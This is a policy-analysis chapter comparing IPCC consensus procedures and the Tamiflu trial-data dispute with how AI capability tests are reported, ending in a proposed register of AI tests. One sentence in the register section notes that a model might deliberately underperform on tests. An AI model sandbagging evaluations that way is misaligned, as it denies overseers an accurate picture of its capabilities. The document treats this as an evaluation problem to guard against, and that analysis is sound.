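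## Climate science: how the IPCC reaches and words its consensus

Better access to models would give AI assessors more evidence, but they would still have to agree on what it means and express how sure they are. The IPCC has worked on both problems since 1988, when the UN created it. Its members are governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports. In August 2021, after more than four years of work, it published the first part of its sixth full assessment, which covers the physical science of climate change.

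### From outline to approved summary

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts meet to draft a report's outline. Governments then decide whether the report should go ahead, and they set its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the elected officers of the relevant working group choose them. The officers try to balance scientific views, regions and genders, and to include both newcomers and people who have written for the IPCC before.

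The table shows how the 2021 report went through these steps. The dates and staffing come mainly from the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021), and the comment counts from an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

| Step | Who acts | The 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Experts draft an outline, which governments approve | May to September 2017 |
| Choice of authors | The working group's officers | January 2018: 198 lead authors and 36 review editors |
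| First draft | Experts comment | 23,462 comments |
| Second draft | Experts and governments comment | 51,387 comments |
| Final draft of the summary | Governments comment | 3,158 comments |
| Approval | Governments approve the summary and accept the chapters | Published 9 August 2021 |

The Climate Service Center's *IPCC made easy* (2023) credits the report to 234 authors from 66 countries. This total combines the lead authors with the review editors, who don't write chapters but check that the authors deal properly with comments. Another 615 people contributed material at the authors' request.

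Experts can volunteer to review IPCC drafts. For the 2021 report, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers with the final report. A reader who suspects that an oil-exporting country tried to soften a chapter can look up what it asked for and how the authors replied, but readers of the 2026 Report can't do this for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

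Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the chapters, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't debated each sentence. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists can veto any change to the summary that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus. But the IPCC's written rules provide only for consulting the lead authors so that the summary matches the chapters. The rules also allow authors to change a chapter afterwards to match the summary, if they list the changes, so governments' wording can end up in the scientists' text.

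Because governments have this influence, they find it hard to disown the result. Bommasani notes that once they have endorsed a summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate negotiations. The 2026 Report avoided this bargaining, but the United States could decline to sign it.

The IPCC's authors drew on more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 13,487 different references, so the official figure may have been counted differently. The IPCC report appeared 190 days after that cut-off, compared with 64 days for the 2026 Report.

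### Fixed words for uncertainty

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how authors should express uncertainty. Authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both grades to judge their confidence in the finding, on five levels from very low to very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for it, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same grades.

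Confidence is not a probability. If authors have statistics, model results or a formal survey of experts, they can also say how probable an outcome is, using words with fixed ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

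These ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the chance is 70% or 95%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer plain numbers when authors have enough information to give them.

IPCC authors should use a probability word on its own only if their confidence in the finding is high or very high. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They could say that a coin known to be fair is about as likely as not to land heads, but if nobody had examined the coin, they would have to report limited evidence instead.

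Each key finding also needs a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind it. In the 2021 report, the summary cites the relevant chapter sections in curly brackets. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion, which would take an AI panel almost no effort.

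IPCC authors have not applied the scheme uniformly. The three working groups favoured different scales in the 2007 assessment, and author teams in the next one still linked confidence and probability in different ways.

### Trying the scheme on an AI claim

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 Report states that the most capable systems succeed half the time on software tasks that take people "just over two hours". An IPCC author would first specify exactly what this measures. The best candidate for the most capable system before the evidence cut-off was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

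METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its software tasks is about one to six hours, so an author might write that the horizon is "very likely" within that range. But the interval doesn't cover the possibility that METR chose unrepresentative tasks. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty that comes from how they have framed the problem. A careful author would therefore use the weaker term "likely".

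This sentence is clumsier than "just over two hours", but it would have stayed accurate for longer. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The same rise would have raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to about 4 hours 10 minutes, still inside the range.

A minister probably cares less about METR's tasks than about whether AI can take over two hours of a programmer's ordinary work. The evidence for this broader claim would have been METR's tidy tasks and a few conflicting studies of programmers who used AI as an assistant. "Limited evidence, low agreement" seems a fair grade, so the author should not assign a level of confidence. The scheme works here as well, because the minister can see that the precise number applies only to the test.

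The IPCC's scale fails when a developer has unpublished evidence, because it has no term for evidence that exists but that assessors can't read. Suppose a company had recorded its agents' completion rate on thousands of ordinary programming jobs. An outside author who couldn't see the records would have to write "limited evidence", as if nobody had counted. An AI panel could add a term such as "limited public evidence; the developer holds more", but it would first have to find out that the records existed.

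The scale also doesn't indicate how long a finding will stay accurate. "Likely" can remain the right word for a named model on a named set of tasks, but a finding about "the most capable systems" becomes wrong when a better model appears.

### Why climate scientists can check more

Several research groups separately calculate the world's average temperature from overlapping records from weather stations, ships and buoys, and others can repeat their calculations. Modelling centres in many countries run the same experiments and put the results in public archives, so a scientist in Kenya can compare a German model with a Japanese one without permission from either centre. Some models share code and assumptions, so they are not fully independent, but outsiders can study how much this matters.

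The IPCC has made its work easier to check as well. The web page of the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021) links to the data behind the summary's figures, which anyone may reuse under an open licence. IPCC authors may use unpublished material only if experts and reviewers can get it. Under that rule, an AI panel could cite a system card, which is public, but could cite a developer's confidential test records only if the developer first opened them to every reviewer who asked.

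Climate assessors also have more time because their subject changes more slowly. At the recent rate of about 0.2°C a decade, the world warmed by roughly 0.01°C in the 190 days between the 2021 report's cut-off and its publication. METR's trends imply that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 2 to 4.4 over the same number of days.

### The sea-level range that left out part of the ice

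In 2007 the IPCC published a misleading projection of sea-level rise, even though it had open data. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with 1980–1999. The range included the expansion of warming water, melting from glaciers and ice sheets, and a continued flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea at the 1993–2003 rate. It left out any future acceleration of that flow because models could not yet simulate it reliably, although satellites had already shown some of the glaciers speeding up.

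The report disclosed this. It stated that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow grew in step with temperature, which would bring the top of the range to between 69 and 79 centimetres. It added that larger values were possible and that it could not give an upper bound. But the highest figure in the table was still 59 centimetres. The IPCC's previous assessment, in 2001, had given a maximum of 88 centimetres by 2100, so an official reading quickly could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

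Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, and three colleagues criticised the projection in the journal *Science* the same year. Bommasani summarises their general argument as follows. A panel that seeks consensus favours expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because experts can agree on those. It may then leave out or play down extreme possibilities that governments also need to consider. Bommasani adds that AI experts disagree most about these extreme risks.

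The criticism is fair, but the alternative was not obvious. The authors could not have put a figure on the missing ice without claiming knowledge that nobody had. Their mistake was to print a range that looked complete beside a warning that it wasn't. "At least 18 to 59 centimetres, with an unknown addition from faster ice flow" would have been just as honest and much harder to misread.

In later assessments, the IPCC gave more attention to improbable extremes. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors in 2010 to provide information on them, because an unlikely outcome can do great damage. The 2021 report included low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes among its new topics. For a future with very high emissions, it gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014. Its authors stated separately, with low confidence, that they could not rule out a rise approaching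 two metres, because ice sheets are poorly understood.

Anthropic used almost the same words about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, but a sceptical reader can look up the studies of ice sheets. Published AI test scores are also incomplete, as the 2007 range was, because they leave out models that companies have not released. Including those models could only raise the best score, so a panel that reports the best public score should write "at least" in front of it.

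### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The 2007 assessment also contained a mistake. Its chapter on Asia said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 and called the likelihood "very high". The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left the date in. The "very high" label probably made the poorly sourced claim more persuasive.

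The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. According to a summary by IISD, an environmental research institute, the IPCC said in a statement that no such exercise could be completely free of errors. The IPCC and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. According to Hicks and Ward, the council published its review in August 2010, and the IPCC made several improvements.

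The academies wanted review editors to ensure that authors responded to serious objections. They also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements with little evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues took up key parts of this advice in their guidance. In May 2011 the IPCC adopted a protocol for suspected errors, which anyone can report by chapter, page and line. That November the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures on the transparency of reviews and on the sessions at which governments approve summaries.

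Even almost 40 comments per reviewer don't guarantee accuracy if authors can ignore a correct one. Critics could expose the IPCC's glacier error because they could trace the reference to its source. The UN Panel's mistake about AI-written code is just as easy to trace. But if a developer miscounts the results of an unpublished test, outsiders have no reference to check.

### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

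In 2023 Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC, but doubted that it could build a scientific consensus. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and no well-established discipline to separate the experts from the governments that would nominate them. The researchers suggested that the commission might hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more work on these risks. They also thought that rapid AI progress might call for smaller, less formal panels with less political authority.

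Bommasani, who wrote before the UN Panel existed, would have NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 participants in 2024, build consensus among researchers. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best synthesis of evidence, but thinks that summarising findings differs from getting researchers to agree. NeurIPS could set up a permanent working group, invite papers on disputed policy questions, hold debates and survey researchers before and after the conference. He suggests starting with which tests of AI systems are trustworthy and whether laws should use training compute to decide which models to regulate.

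The surveys are the most useful part of this plan. They would show how opinion divides, which neither AI panel reports, and NeurIPS could repeat them every year. Agreement on good tests would also give assessors a standard for judging system cards. But researchers can agree on the best test for biological risk and still not know how a model scored on it. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for funding. Bommasani believes rules like those it uses for conflicts of interest in peer review could manage this, but that may be optimistic when the dispute concerns a sponsor's legal duties.

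*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the probability and severity of harm from AI. Participants liked the idea of a body to compare risk models built by independent groups, as the IPCC does with climate models, but did not work out a design. They also thought that governments with an interest in low estimates had put pressure on the IPCC, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change. They expected AI developers to press for low estimates too, although developers can also gain from alarming claims.

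The objection about speed is easier to test. The IPCC normally requires at least six weeks for the first review and eight for the second. If METR's trends held, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in those 14 weeks. Over the four years that the 2021 report took, it would grow by a factor of more than 200 even on the slower trend. Participants in the workshop preferred to update risk models after important events, such as the release of a much more capable model, as well as on fixed dates.

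Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the IPCC's review depends on evidence reviewers can obtain. Jackson and colleagues report support for "tiered disclosure", in which the public would get the main findings and trusted technical bodies would get the sensitive details. Participants also wanted an independent organisation that companies could report problems to. They cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Either arrangement would move an AI panel away from the IPCC's model, since most reviewers could no longer see all the evidence behind a conclusion.

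Line-by-line approval would also suit AI badly because the few governments with frontier developers under their jurisdiction would have to agree to every sentence about those companies. The United States has already voted against appointing the UN Panel's members. An AI panel would do better to borrow the IPCC's simpler practices: fixed probability words, private estimates before discussion, published answers to reviewers and a public procedure for correcting errors. It could adopt all of these within a one-year cycle, but none would require a company to release any results. Medicine is a closer comparison for that problem, because drug companies also hold the data from their own trials.

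## Influenza drugs: what changed when reviewers obtained withheld trial data

Drug companies run most of the trials of their own products, and for decades they largely decided how much of the results outsiders could read. Roche's influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) is a rare case in which independent reviewers eventually obtained the full trial reports. Governments had by then spent billions of dollars stockpiling the drug, so the case shows how far the full record supported the belief behind those purchases.

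### Why missing trials matter

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every trial that addresses a question, judge each one by rules they set in advance, and combine the results. The combining step, called meta-analysis, produces an average in which larger trials usually count for more. Meta-analysis can't correct for trials the reviewers never see, so if companies withhold a drug's unsuccessful trials, even careful reviewers will mostly be averaging successes.

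*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured this bias for 12 antidepressants. This was possible because companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application for approval, state their methods beforehand, and report the results those methods gave. The FDA's files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and Turner and colleagues searched the journals for each trial.

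| FDA's judgement of the result | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | none | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Trials missing from the journals explain about half of this gap, since the FDA had judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) positive. The other half comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Nine left out the disappointing result on the main outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a better result.

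The journal articles also overstated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still did better than placebo on average.

Reviewers could not have discovered this from the articles alone. A common check is the funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its precision and tends to look lopsided when small, unfavourable trials are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* applied this check to the published results for the same 12 drugs, and none of the plots looked lopsided.

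Reviewers cannot apply the 32% as a standard correction elsewhere. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same comparison for 24 trials of antipsychotics and found that the effect was only slightly larger in the journals, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Ten trials and a stockpile

The FDA approved oseltamivir in 1999. *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser et al., 2003) pooled ten trials with 3,564 patients. Among those with confirmed influenza, the drug produced a 55% reduction in chest complications that led to antibiotic treatment. Hospital admissions fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. Roche sponsored the analysis, and only two of the ten trials had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

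The FDA knew of the same trials but concluded they had not shown a reduction in complications, and it made Roche say so on the label. European regulators accepted some evidence of fewer complications. American health officials went further and said the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most, and perhaps all, of these official claims to Kaiser and colleagues' analysis.

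Britain bought nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013 for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). In its 2008 case for a larger stockpile, the health department assumed that antivirals would cut hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%. A scientific advisory committee had recommended that assumption, although a Cabinet Office review found no published evidence that antivirals reduced deaths and very little that they reduced admissions. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014) that the case for the stockpile was based on judgement rather than evidence.

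### Four years of requests

Cochrane, an international non-profit that produces systematic reviews, endorsed oseltamivir in 2006. In 2009, while its reviewers were updating their work for the British and Australian governments, someone questioned their use of an analysis by Kaiser and colleagues because most of the trials behind it were unpublished, so the reviewers asked Roche for the data.

According to Doshi and colleagues, who were among the reviewers, Roche declined their request for data in October 2009 because another group was starting a similar analysis. It then offered a contract that would have made the data confidential and barred the reviewers from revealing that the contract existed. They refused to sign. In December Roche publicly promised to release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days", but it sent only about 3,200 pages of extracts.

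A clinical study report is the detailed account of a trial that a company prepares for regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and includes many tables, the protocol (the plan that the researchers wrote beforehand) and the plan for analysing the data. Roche's extracts left out the protocols and the full record of changes to them, so the reviewers couldn't check whether the researchers had followed their original plans.

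Roche's reasons for sending no more data kept changing. In August 2010 it questioned the reviewers' independence. In January 2011 it said they had all the data they needed, and in April it said that examining detailed data was the regulators' job. Regulators could do that only if they had the data, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told the reviewers that it did not hold full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

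The EMA released tens of thousands of pages in 2011 after a freedom of information request. Even these incomplete files showed that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published articles mentioned none. But when Cochrane updated its review in January 2012, it still could not assess Tamiflu's effect on complications. Roche agreed in April 2013 to release the reports of all its Tamiflu trials, and the reviewers obtained them that year. Roche later told PMLive that it had handed over 77 reports.

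### What the full reports showed

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) analysed 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, symptoms eased 16.8 hours sooner with the drug, after 6.3 days instead of 7. Taking it preventively also reduced the risk of symptomatic influenza. But the drug caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated.

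The review found no significant effect on hospital admissions among adults. The two groups' admission rates differed by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.78 to 0.91).

Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications. Patients on oseltamivir reported pneumonia less often, by one percentage point, but no trial had defined pneumonia and none of the treatment trials reported cases confirmed by X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not significant. While Roche withheld the trial reports, outsiders could suppose that they contained the answer. When the reviewers read them, they found that nobody had collected the necessary evidence, so withholding was only part of the reason the question had gone unanswered.

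The review did not support the British assumption that the drug would reduce hospital admissions and deaths by 40 to 50%. It didn't refute that assumption for a pandemic either, because the trials mostly covered mild seasonal illness. The National Audit Office had already judged that a stockpile for 25 to 50% of the population would be cost-effective even if the drug worked less well than the government assumed, because a severe pandemic would be so damaging. Better evidence would probably have affected how much Britain bought more than whether it bought any.

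### The *Lancet* analysis and the dispute over method

A year later, a different team reached a more favourable conclusion in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2015). They used individual patients' records from nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients. The table compares their results for adults with the earlier ones.

| | Kaiser and colleagues | Jefferson and colleagues | Dobson and colleagues |
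|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | Those with confirmed influenza | Everyone in the trials | Those with confirmed influenza |
| Time until symptoms eased | Not part of the analysis | 16.8 hours shorter | 25.2 hours shorter |
| Chest complications treated with antibiotics | 55% fewer | Effect on complications unsettled | 44% fewer |
| Hospital admissions | 59% fewer | No significant effect | 63% fewer |

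Roche paid for the *Lancet* analysis through an unrestricted grant to the MUGAS Foundation. According to the funding statement reproduced in CEBM (2015), neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Several of the Cochrane reviewers sent critical letters to the journal.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of patients. If a share f of the patients have influenza, the average effect across everyone is:

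effect on everyone = f × effect on infected patients + (1 − f) × effect on uninfected patients

About two thirds of the patients in Dobson and colleagues' *Lancet* analysis had confirmed influenza. If the drug saves those patients 25.2 hours and does nothing for the rest, the average saving is about 17 hours, almost the same as Jefferson and colleagues' figure. The two teams used somewhat different trials and statistics, so the close match is partly luck. On the same assumption, the *Lancet* analysis's reduction of 1.1 percentage points in admissions would shrink to about 0.7 points across all patients, which is within Jefferson and colleagues' confidence interval.

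Results for infected patients alone suit a doctor who has a positive test and wants to know what the drug does for people with influenza. A government that gives the drug to anyone with a fever should care more about the average across everyone in the trial. Counting everyone also preserves the benefit of random assignment, which makes the two groups comparable at the start. Laboratories may confirm an infection later by looking for a rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found that patients on oseltamivir were less likely to show one. If the drug affects who counts as infected, the infected patients in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

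The result on hospital admissions also rests on only 31 admitted patients. In *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Hurt and Kelly (2016) find it less convincing than the result on symptoms, partly because the trials counted admissions for any cause.

Roche's funding cannot explain every favourable finding. *Oseltamivir and Risk of Lower Respiratory Tract Complications* (Hernán and Lipsitch, 2011), an independent reanalysis of 11 trials, found that oseltamivir reduced complications requiring antibiotics by 28% among all patients and by 37% among those with confirmed influenza. Both reductions are smaller than the 55% that Kaiser and colleagues had reported.

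Newer trials have not supported the claim that oseltamivir reduces hospital admissions. I.M. Matters' *Oseltamivir didn't reduce hospitalization risk from influenza, did have adverse effects* (2023) describes an analysis of 15 trials with 6,295 infected outpatients, which found no significant reduction. The analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, acknowledges that it could have missed a small benefit because few of these fairly young patients went to hospital.

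For severely ill patients, the evidence comes from observational studies, in which doctors chose who got the drug instead of assigning it at random. Hurt and Kelly cite one analysis of more than 29,000 patients from the 2009 pandemic, also funded by Roche, in which adults treated within 48 hours had half the odds of dying. Based on this evidence, Hurt and Kelly support stockpiling the drug for severe cases, although they accept that such studies can be biased.

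Releasing the reports therefore did not settle the dispute over complications, but the two sides now largely agree that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day and causes vomiting. They now argue about which patients to count instead of what Roche's files contained, and other researchers can judge that question for themselves.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Cochrane reviewers had three advantages that AI assessors mostly lack.

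| Advantage | Oseltamivir | Tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A list of what had been done | Reviewers assembled one from trial registries, regulators and Roche | Outsiders know of the tests that developers or outside testers choose to mention |
| Written protocols | The trials had them, though they left pneumonia undefined | Some outside studies have them, but system cards often omit the criteria for a decision |
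| Files at a regulator | The FDA and the EMA held many, with gaps at the EMA | EU officials can demand documents, but have no standing archive of complete test records |

The most important difference is that no outsider has the full list of a developer's internal tests. Turner and colleagues could say that 23 of 74 trials were missing because the FDA knew of all 74, but nobody can calculate such a figure for system cards. The direction of the bias is also less predictable than for drugs, because a developer may gain from either a low or a high score on a test of dangerous abilities.

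Some AI tests have clearer protocols than others. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had a main outcome and a planned sample size, whereas OpenAI published no pass mark for its biology tests of ChatGPT agent. A rigid protocol can also harm capability testing, because testers want to know the most a model can do and should try a better prompt if they think of one halfway through. They could still set in advance the question, the minimum effort and the score that would change a decision, and then record every attempt.

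Regulators have drug companies' files because a company can't sell a medicine without approval. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place duties on developers but don't require them to get approval before releasing a model. Even when a regulator has the files, other public bodies may not be able to use them. In Britain, the medicines regulator did not routinely share companies' evidence with NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to use, so NICE had to ask the companies for it again.

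AI assessors have one advantage over the Tamiflu reviewers, because they can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, whereas repeating Roche's trials would have been expensive. But delay is a greater problem for AI. Roche was selling the same drug in 2013 as in 1999, so the reviewers' findings were still useful after a four-year wait. After the same wait, findings about a frontier model would probably describe a product that is no longer sold.

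### A register of AI tests

Medicine's main remedy for selective publication is to register trials before they begin. By 2008, 12 journals had agreed to accept only trials registered in advance, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. Registration stops researchers from quietly changing their hypothesis after seeing the data.

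A developer could register a test of a frontier model in the same way. The entry would list the model version, the question, the tasks, the tools and computing power allowed, and the result that would trigger extra safeguards. Afterwards the developer would record whether it finished the test and whether it published the result, with a reason if it did not. If a system card then left out some registered tests, assessors would know which results were missing and could ask for them by name.

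A register would also show how many attempts a developer made before reporting a score. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts on a benchmark, and luck alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the ten will on average be about three points above the model's typical score. Readers can allow for that only if they know how many attempts there were.

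The register would not contain enough detail to judge the quality of a test. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German study of 16 drug assessments, in which full clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items that reviewers needed. Reports in trial registries did so for 51%, and journal articles for 46%. In AI, the equivalent details would include the prompts, the model's answers and the grading rules.

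A register would also not show whether a model had memorised the questions or deliberately underperformed. It would miss informal experiments that staff did not regard as tests, and a developer could hide hundreds of runs behind one vague entry. Medicine has not solved the problem of coverage either. The Public Accounts Committee found in 2014 that no registry covered all trials of the treatments then in use. Some entries might need a restricted section because they are sensitive. For example, a title could reveal which step in making a weapon a company was worried about.

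International panels can't compel developers to register tests. Journals couldn't compel drug companies to register trials either, but the companies wanted to publish in them, and a panel's citation probably has some value to a developer too. A panel shouldn't ignore unregistered results altogether, because one of them might be the first warning of a dangerous capability. It could mark them, as the 2026 Report marks company sources.
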